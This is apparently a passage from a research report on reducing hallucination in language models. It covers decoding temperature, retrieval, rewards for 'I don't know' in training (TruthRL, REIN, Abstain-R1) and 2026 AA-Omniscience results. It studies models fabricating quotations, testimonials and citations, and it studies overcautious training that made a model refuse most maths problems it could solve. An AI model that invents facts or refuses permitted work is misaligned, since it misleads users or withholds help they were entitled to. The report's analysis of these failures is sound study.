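Rigid formats may also weaken reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study, compared three ways of getting an answer in a fixed format. The strictest used a setting that enforces JSON, a standard layout of labelled fields. A looser method only asked for the format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer freely and then convert its answer. The study found that strict formats could hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification, in which the model picks from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, did much better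 with the JSON setting on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test. Answering freely and converting afterwards barely lowered most models' performance.

It is debatable whether the format itself caused the harm. A strict format might interfere with the model's reasoning, or it might leave no room for reasoning, for example by asking for the answer before the explanation. Letting the model answer freely first avoids both problems, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. Developers can guard against the second by putting the explanation first. The form that Le Jeune and colleagues used for their stories begins with a field called "aaa_reasoning", presumably to keep it first in alphabetical order.

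A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it fills in a form, so a strict format should hurt its performance less than it hurt the non-reasoning models of 2024. Reasoning first doesn't help if the form requires a value the model doesn't have. Berenstein reports that in the 2025 round of Phare, reasoning helped little with tool use, and only Google's Gemini models had improved much on earlier generations.

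### Always choosing the likeliest word

Before a model writes each token, it gives every candidate a score. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how these scores z turn into probabilities. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely candidate, and as τ approaches zero the model always picks it, which is known as greedy decoding. A model that never picks an unlikely option will not necessarily make fewer things up.

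Suppose, though, that a model gives a false birthday a probability of 50%, the right one 30% and another false one 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first false date rises to 66% and the right one falls to 24%. Near zero, the model gives the first false date every time. If the right date had started at 50%, it would have risen to 66% instead. Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest answer more likely whether or not it is right, which is why *Toward Epistemic Stability* doesn't count it as a way to reduce hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that greedy decoding can commit a model to an early mistake that influences later words.

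Greedy decoding can even suppress an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 22% chance each of starting its reply with "Unknown", "Sorry" or "I", all of which lead to some version of "I don't know", and a 34% chance of starting with the "3" of "3 July". With ordinary sampling, it would decline about two times in three. With greedy decoding, it would always give the date, because the admissions split their probability between three openings.

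*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested how persistent models' confident errors are. It took false answers from Mistral and Qwen models and generated each answer ten more times at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. At 0.5 or below, 82% to 86% of the new answers repeated the same false name. At 0.7, 68% of Mistral's and 72% of Qwen's still did, and fewer than 7.1% of the new answers gave the correct name. At 1.0, the false name appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and was no more accurate. Because the experiment started from confident errors, it doesn't show how temperature affects errors that a model makes only occasionally.

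For those, a low temperature may well help. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) found that the factual consistency of Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of molecules fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. But removing all the randomness still leaves false claims. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies with greedy decoding, between 5.5% and 9.5% of the facts were wrong.

Randomness can also be useful, because differences between a model's answers are a sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues' method of abstaining when two answers disagree depends on randomness, because greedy decoding would nearly always produce the same answer twice. A user who asked ChatGPT about one of the business hypotheses ten times at temperature zero might see "true" every time and never learn that the model was evenly split. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) looks for doubtful words as the model writes, samples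 alternatives for them, and keeps the more reliable versions. It consistently beat greedy decoding on TriviaQA, but it needed extra computation.

### Answers limited to supplied text

Developers can also give a model a set of documents and tell it to use nothing else. Often a search program picks the documents for each question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model has much less need to guess a birthday if the documents include it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the method has begun to make answers more accurate, but not perfect.

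Several kinds of error remain. The model can add details from memory, as DeepSeek-R1 did in its summaries, misread the text, or ignore it. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT mente?* describes a user who asks a chatbot to pick the ten best customer testimonials from a spreadsheet and gets ten convincing quotations, none of which are in the file. The documents may also be wrong. If the search program returned the satirical article behind the question about elite units, a model could report it faithfully and still misinform the user.

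A citation doesn't prove that the model followed the source. On the HalluHard test, GPT-5.2 often cited genuine papers that didn't support its claims. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested assistants on news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one major problem in 45% of the responses, and missing or misleading citations in almost a third, according to SUCCESS's *How to Fact-Check Chatbot Answers Without Slowing Down Work*. These assistants could also use what they had learned in training, so the figures apply more to answers that come with sources than to answers restricted to those sources.

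Asking a model to list references from memory is weaker still. None of the five chatbots in a *BMJ Open* study produced a fully accurate list, according to HealthDay's summary, *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The researchers ran the test in February 2025, so newer models may do better.

Recent measurements of the stricter arrangement are easy to misread. One part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), called Grounding, checks whether long answers stick to the documents provided. 80 Level reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first on the whole suite with 68.8%, but that score also covers questions about images, facts recalled from memory and web searches, so it doesn't mean that the model strayed from its documents in nearly a third of its answers.

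Allowing only exact quotations would remove more errors, because ordinary software can check whether each quotation appears in the source. This check would have caught the invented testimonials. Axios reports that the New York Times found made-up quotations in a published work in May 2026, and the check might have caught some of those too. A simple text search wouldn't detect a quotation that is out of context, comes from an unreliable document or fails to answer the question.

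A system restricted to a set of documents cannot answer questions they don't cover, even if the model could otherwise answer them correctly. Under a quotation rule, it also cannot answer questions that take a step of reasoning. For example, one document might give 1973 as the year Picasso died and another might list Pink Floyd's albums by year, but neither contains a sentence saying which album came out in the year he died. The system could show both passages and leave the user to combine them. Of all the restrictions on answers, the quotation rule comes closest to giving up reasoning for truthfulness.

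### Removing claims, allowing abstention and forcing a guess

These restrictions do quite different things when a model lacks an answer.

| Restriction | Effect when the model lacks the answer |
|---|---|
| Word limit on a long description | Removes claims, more of them weak than strong |
| Exact quotations only | Removes claims that no document states |
| Form with an "unknown" option | Permits abstention |
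| Supplied documents, with permission to say that they lack the answer | Permits abstention |
| A few words in reply to a question with a false premise | Tends to force a guess |
| Required field, number only, or yes or no | Forces a guess |

A low temperature doesn't reliably do any of these things, because it only makes the model repeat its most likely response. That response may be true, false or "I don't know".

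A small change in wording can move a restriction from one group to another. The AA-Omniscience prompt does this by requiring only the answer but allowing the model to say it doesn't know. Punto Informatico recommends giving a chatbot a fixed sentence to use whenever it has no verified source, and telling it not to invent studies, quotations or figures. It cites a clinical test of six models in which an explicit instruction against making things up cut the average hallucination rate from about 66% to about 44%, even though the models could reason as much as before.

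## Rewarding "I don't know" instead of weakening reasoning

An instruction in the prompt has to work against habits the model learned in training. A developer can also change the training to penalize wrong answers but not "I don't know". The model then keeps its reasoning and can use some of it to decide whether to answer.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

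p − (1 − p)L

This is better than the zero for abstaining only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the developer sets t equal to L/(1 + L) and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The first version of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.

| Chance of being right | Binary grading | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
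|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline. Binary grading would have it guess even at 30%.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, so answering scores better on average only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

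The rule doesn't help if the model misjudges its own chances. Under a penalty of 3, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Training therefore has to teach the model to estimate p as well as to respond to the penalty.

### Training with three outcomes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were already ordinary assistants, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a problem, with three right, four wrong and one "I don't know", this penalty makes the average reward −1/8. The abstention scores 0, which is above average, so training makes declining more likely, whereas binary grading made it less likely. If five attempts had been right and two wrong, the average would have been 3/8 and training would have discouraged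 the abstention.

The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. They also trained each model with a two-outcome reward, which treated an abstention like a wrong answer. The table gives results as shares of all questions, averaged over the four tests. Each cell lists the results for the original model, after two-outcome training, and after TruthRL, in that order.

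| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 32.1% → 36.7% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 63.3% → 20.5% |
| Llama | Yes | 37.7% → 52.2% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 47.7% → 18.8% |
| Qwen | No | 22.7% → 28.6% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 70.6% → 12.9% |
| Qwen | Yes | 38.6% → 47.9% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 50.1% → 14.6% |

Compared with the original models, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 61% to 79%, while the share of right answers changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. Two-outcome training got 6 to 10 more questions per hundred right than TruthRL, but TruthRL avoided three to eight wrong answers for each right answer it gave up.

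The refusals were mostly sensible. On a group of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. With two-outcome training instead, it got nearly all of them wrong. On questions comparing two named things, its wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, although it declined only about four percentage points more often.

TruthRL doesn't seem to have weakened reasoning either. On GSM8K, the Llama model got 84.6% right after the training, up from 83.0%, and 12.7% wrong, down from 16.3%. But GSM8K's problems are at primary-school level, so they are a weak test of whether the model can still do harder reasoning.

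A developer may prefer not to fix the threshold during training. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to judge forecasts. If a model is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.36 points on average by stating 60%, but only 0.2 by claiming certainty. An honest model earns p² on average, so it still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

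Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The model still answers every question, so it withholds no correct answers unless someone sets a confidence threshold. A hospital and a quiz app could set different thresholds for the same model.

### Missing information, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

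TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward whatever the reason. Zhai and colleagues instead reward a model for recognising that a question lacks necessary information and for saying what is missing. In one of their problems, the model is given cos(arctan x) = x and must find x² + y, but y is never defined.

On an answerable question, the reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what information is missing. Correct formatting earns a separate point. This reward wouldn't discourage a model from inventing birthdays, because a birthday question has an answer, so "I don't know" would score −1 and a wrong guess would score 0.

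The resulting model, Abstain-R1, is a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The table compares it with other versions on the researchers' own test.

| Version | Right, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
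| Trained without the −1 for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to decline lowered accuracy by about ten points. That version hardly ever declined, and it was right on about 68% of the questions it attempted, compared with 71.9% for Abstain-R1. The loss therefore looks like a result of excessive caution rather than weaker reasoning.

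A prompt with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the rise in refusals without any training. Abstain-R1 more often declined and correctly identified the problem, doing so on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44.4% for the prompted model.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both faulty reasoning and missing knowledge. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". One part of the reward checks whether the reflection judged the draft correctly. Another depends on 16 attempts at the same question. Abstaining earns a point if none of them is right and loses a point if any is.

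Huang and colleagues used only GSM8K problems for this reinforcement learning, then tested the model on GSM8K, harder maths problems, and two sets of commonsense and science questions. The table compares REIN with ordinary reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B. The wrong-answer figures follow from the published accuracy and coverage.

| Test | Right, ordinary → REIN | Wrong, ordinary → REIN | No answer, REIN |
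|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4% → 85.0% | 13.6% → 8.8% | 6.2% |
| MATH-500 | 49.7% → 50.9% | 50.3% → 32.6% | 16.5% |
| StrategyQA | 68.4% → 69.2% | 31.6% → 21.6% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.2% → 80.9% | 21.8% → 12.6% | 6.5% |

REIN gave about a third fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. Another method, S²R, which rewards a model for checking and correcting its work, gave more right answers, averaging 74.1% against REIN's 71.5%. Huang and colleagues accept that S²R is the better choice for a developer for whom errors do no harm.

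The paper's main result is that a "hallucination proxy" fell by 58% to 72% relative to the base models, with average coverage of 86% to 91%. The proxy is the share of wrong drafts that the model marks as correct in its reflection, and it can fall without the final answers improving much. Across the four tests, the trained Qwen model wrote 747 wrong drafts. It corrected 82 of them and abstained on 210, but gave a wrong final answer after the other 455. In one example, when solving x² − 4 = 0, the model noted in its reflection that it had listed only one of the two roots, but still answered "2". Wrong final answers fell by a little under half, from about 35% of questions for the base model to 19%.

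Huang and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Its scores before training are identical to the ordinary Llama model's on every test, which looks like a copying error. A better comparison is with a version trained to reflect but not to abstain, which got 74.3% of MATH-500 right and 25.7% wrong, while full REIN got 74.1% right and 17.9% wrong.

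### How a model could tell that it doesn't know

These methods need some signal inside the model that separates what it knows from what it doesn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes one in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features leads the model to say it can't answer. This group is active by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress it.

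When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features suppressed the refusal and Claude answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the refusal stayed active. They then artificially switched on the familiar-name features, and Claude claimed that Batkin played chess. Changing the features changed the answer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

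The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named one he didn't write. The researchers suggest that recognising his name suppressed the refusal, even though Claude didn't have the answer. A similar failure could explain why a model gives a false birthday for someone whose name appears often in the training text but whose birthday doesn't. Reasoning might help if the model used it to look for the specific fact instead of relying on the familiar name.

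In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, and that these neurons already existed in the base models. Strengthening them made the models more compliant, for example with questions based on a false premise. But neurons that predict a behavior need not be special, as Ke and colleagues found when studying needless tool calls.

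A developer can also estimate confidence from a model's output. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on one fixed set of answers. They scored each by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

| Signal | Passes through the model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its own answer | 1 | 71% | 69% |
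| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 2 | 78% | 72% |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 16 | 85% | 79% |
| REIN's reflection | 1 | 86% | 79% |
| Reflection and agreement together | 17 | 88% | 82% |

All the signals help identify wrong answers, but they would still misjudge many. If the model skips the 20% of MATH-500 questions on which it seems least confident, its accuracy rises from 55% on all the questions to only 63.5% on the rest, even with the best signal. The model makes some of the remaining errors confidently, repeating the same wrong answer, so agreement between its answers can't reveal them.

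### Excessive caution and a moving boundary

An unreliable signal does more harm when training pushes a model hard towards abstaining. In R-Tuning, an older method, the developer finds questions the model can't answer and fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues' version counted a question as unknown if none of 256 attempts was right. After this training on CRAG, the Llama model declined 91.3% of GSM8K problems and got only 2.4% right, although it had solved 83% of them before. Huang and colleagues trained their version on different questions, and it still attempted most of GSM8K, so the effect depends heavily on the choice of training questions.

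A fixed list of unknown questions also goes out of date, because as training continues the model may learn to solve some questions on the list and become unable to solve others. Wei and colleagues added such a list to TruthRL and gave the model a full point for abstaining on the listed questions. The average score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list staying fixed while the model changed.

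REIN handles this by using the current model's 16 attempts at each question to judge again whether the model can solve it, but 16 attempts can mislead in both directions. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and the reward will encourage the model to give up on a problem it can sometimes solve. In the other 81% of cases, at least one attempt succeeds, so the reward penalizes abstention even though any one answer is 90% likely to be wrong. REIN therefore measures whether the model can ever get a question right, but a user would want to know whether a particular answer is likely to be right.

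REIN's refusals were fairly accurate. For 78% to 83% of the questions it declined, depending on the test, none of 64 attempts gave a right answer. But it still tried to answer around 30% of the questions on which all 64 attempts failed. It declined more often as problems got harder, from 3.2% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 31.8% at the hardest.

### A penalty that depends on the use

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false capacity limit for a lift. A model trained at one threshold will be too cautious for some people and too reckless for others.

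An experiment in TruthRL shows how much the choice matters. Wei and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 but varied the reward for abstaining, which amounts to changing the threshold. They tested the Llama model on CRAG with documents. The last two columns give right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, counting each wrong answer once in one column and three times in the other.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
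|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for "I don't know" is best and that a positive one makes the model abstain too often. That holds under their score, which penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If the penalty is three times as large, the most cautious of the three versions is best.

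Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the prompt, so that a single model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with the four frontier models from their earlier experiment. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which means that the model usually declines some questions it could answer correctly.

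The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better declining every question. Even these models couldn't judge their own confidence well enough to follow the rule. People also rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the model would usually have to work out the stakes itself.

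A long answer is harder still, because a model can be right about most of it. If an answer makes 20 independent claims that are each 95% reliable, at least one is probably false. With a 75% threshold for the whole answer, the model should therefore decline, but with the same threshold for each claim, it should keep all 20. Scoring each claim makes more sense, but the training software then has to split the answer into claims and check them, much as FSPO does with sentences. A model could also learn to make its claims too vague to be false. Ravikumar leaves long answers and conversations as an open problem, and notes that much of the unreliability people encounter is in those settings.

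### Changing the leaderboards

A model trained for honesty can still rank poorly on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. In September 2026, Ravikumar argued that calibrated abstention won't become standard until the main benchmarks reward it. He cites three results. Yin and colleagues couldn't fix invented tool calls through prompting or preference training without making the model less useful. Suleymanov and colleagues found that small models asked to remove sensitive inferences from a text often deleted most of it, while large models rewrote it. Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system that always answers, and does so consistently across different phrasings of a question, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem.

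These results have too little in common to support the argument. Ravikumar acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to current models and that the three failures have different causes. TruthRL and REIN are better evidence for rewarding abstention than Yin and colleagues' failed remedies, although TruthRL and REIN concern other kinds of questions.

His practical proposals don't depend on the theorem. He wants benchmarks to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, report how often each model declines, publish measures of calibration, and identify questions on which declining is correct. He also re-scored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth when each wrong answer lost a point, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. Every model scored below zero with this penalty, so a program that always said "I don't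 know" would have come first.

That would be a useless winner. Ravikumar suggests publishing the ranking at many penalties so that readers can use the one that fits their needs. He also wants separate figures for different languages and groups. A model might decline far more medical questions in Swahili than in English, and a single average would hide the difference.

The objection Ravikumar takes most seriously is that honesty training already works without any change to the benchmarks. OpenAI's results support it, since gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Ravikumar accepts that such training has helped but thinks it will miss cases where a model is confident in a wrong answer. He says he would stop calling benchmark reform a precondition if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable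 test of abstention. For now, it seems that better scoring would help, but the evidence doesn't show that progress depends on it.

### Would people use a model that often declines?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection in The Conversation in September 2025, soon after OpenAI published its explanation of hallucination. He argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would quickly leave for a system that sounded confident. He added that estimating confidence properly takes extra computation, which is easier to justify in medicine or finance than in a free chatbot.

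The experiments give the objection some support. After TruthRL, the Llama model declined to answer nearly half of the questions when it had no documents. But declining should be compared with what users would otherwise have received, which is a guess when no model can answer the question. With REIN, about 10% of questions went unanswered on average, and users would have received about as many right answers as with ordinary training.

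A refusal can also be more useful than a bare "I don't know". Abstain-R1 tries to identify the missing information so the user can supply it. A model trained with RLCR can give its best guess along with its confidence, so a casual user still gets an answer. Users can also ask for a guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5.

The amount of computation depends on the method. Asking a model for 16 answers and comparing them takes a lot, but REIN's reflection was about as informative and needed only one response. TruthRL adds no separate check when the model is in use.

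None of this shows that users would stay with a model that says "I don't know." Software graded the answers in these experiments. People often don't know when a fluent answer is false, so they may prefer a model that misleads them. A company competing for these users has a reason to set a low threshold for answering, even if its model could abstain well.

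## Frontier models in 2026: strong reasoning with high and low hallucination rates

The strongest commercial models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, the test that prompts models for just an answer but lets them respond that they don't know. If strong reasoning made fabrication unavoidable, the strongest reasoners should guess most often on this test. Some of them did in 2025, but by autumn 2026 one of the strongest had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard.

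### How the test scores a model

Version 1 has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. An automated system built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The models being tested must answer from memory.

A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate h is the share of wrong answers among those that weren't correct, so if a is accuracy, the share of all questions answered wrongly is h(1 − a), and

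net score = a − h(1 − a)

Any two of these figures therefore give the third. Because Artificial Analysis' headline results name only the top three models on each measure, many of the figures below come from this formula. Rounding could put them off by a point or two.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get by always replying "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first. Its net score was 4.8 and its hallucination rate was 48%, so it got about 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong.

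GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models at launch, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model. The announcement gives Haiku's rate as both 28% and 26%. A reader could easily have concluded from these results that more capable models fabricate more.

### GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of April 2026. Its hallucination rate of 86% applies only to the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right. It answered 37 of those wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 6. Its net score of 20 is 57 minus 37.

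Claude Opus 4.7 answered fewer questions correctly but had a higher net score, 26. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most 56%. It therefore got at most about 30% of the questions wrong, which puts its hallucination rate at 68% or less.

The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. It missed the top three on net score, which required a score of 20. Given its 17% hallucination rate, its accuracy therefore can't have been above about 32%. At 32% accuracy, it would have given 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined or partly answered 56.

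All three models reason, yet they guess at very different rates. Grok guessed less often than GPT-5.5, but it also gave at least 25 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Under the test's scoring, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Grok. If the test deducted three points instead, GPT-5.5 would score −54, and Grok would do better whatever its accuracy.

### Newer models that reason better and guess less

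Comparing later models from the same companies with their predecessors is more informative, because some of them answer about as many questions correctly but guess much less. All results in the table are for version 1 of the test. The wrong and unanswered columns are calculated, as are Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate and the net scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. "Unanswered" includes partial answers.

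| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 44 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56%, one point above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two models' factual knowledge was probably very similar. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about half as many wrong answers. It also reasoned better. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it set new records on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles), GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

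Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, designed it to sustain deep reasoning on complex questions. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many tests, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, a programming test, close to GPT-6 Astra's 59%. Google's models became much more capable while their wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from 40 to 7 per 100 questions.

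Argon left 42% of the questions unanswered, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it got 12 fewer per 100 right than Astra. It didn't become cautious by thinking less, because it wrote about 62,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, more than twice Astra's 27,000. However, those tasks include long programming jobs, so the figures don't show how long either model thought about a factual question.

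Argon and Astra have the same net score because Argon gives 12 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones. A user who deducts three points for each wrong answer would strongly prefer Argon, which would score 29 to Astra's 6.

OpenAI's models moved in the same direction. Astra got six more questions per 100 right than GPT-5.5 and 18 fewer wrong. Greater knowledge must explain part of that improvement, but less guessing explains most of it. Tom's Hardware reports Astra's hallucination rate as 51%, while Engadget reports 54%. At 63% accuracy, the higher rate would mean one more wrong answer per 100 questions, so the comparison barely changes.

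### Version 1.1 and the Gemini 4 models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that most models could answer, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing scores between the two versions. Argon's rate, for example, is 15% on version 1 and 4% on version 1.1, but this doesn't show that Argon improved.

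On 1 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, first on net score with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, followed by Carbon at 11%.

Carbon's two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable got 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable's hallucination rate must therefore be near 69%. A user who chose Carbon over Fable would get nine fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

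Argon's accuracy on version 1.1 was probably no higher than 49%, because it gave so few wrong answers that a higher accuracy would have put it in the top three on net score. With accuracy in that range, it would have answered between 2% and 4% of the questions wrongly and left about half or more unanswered. Carbon seems to have more knowledge than Argon, but it is somewhat less cautious.

Some press reports mix up the two models. Argon is the least likely to hallucinate, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says Carbon is. The article also takes Carbon's score of 54 out of a possible 100 to mean that even the best models are far from reliable. But Carbon loses most of the missing points by declining questions, which a user would notice, and comparatively few by stating falsehoods.

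Carbon is also one of the strongest models overall. It scored 59 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and ten above Fable 5.1, and came first on four of the nine tests. One of those tests is AA-Omniscience, whose accuracy score makes up 10% of the index and whose score for avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. At those weights, AA-Omniscience accounts for about two of the ten points between Carbon and Fable, so Carbon would still be well ahead without it. Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 could come entirely from its caution.

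The leaderboards show little about the effect of turning thinking down. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right at maximum effort and 67% one setting lower. On version 1, GPT-5.5 gained one point of accuracy between high and extra-high effort, while Astra's net score fell from 44 to 43. The headline results don't compare any model with and without thinking, so Zhao and colleagues' experiments are still a better guide to choosing between the two.

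### A low rate from a model that knows little

MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model, had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1 of *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' September 2026 leaderboard. Its name suggests that it has about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and almost nobody would choose it for its knowledge. G9v3-3B, also a small model judging by its name, was next at 12%.

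MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy isn't among the headline results, but its 1% hallucination rate means it answered at most about one question in 100 wrongly. If it got 3 of every 100 questions right, it would have got one wrong and left 96 unanswered, for a net score of 2. A model that got 60% right with the same hallucination rate would have a net score of about 60 and would be far more useful as a source of facts.

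A developer who wanted only a low hallucination rate could therefore use a very small model that declines to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B's low rate doesn't show that weaker reasoning reduces hallucination, because the model is also much smaller and probably lacks most of the knowledge that larger models have. Grok 4.20 and Argon have both low rates and strong reasoning.

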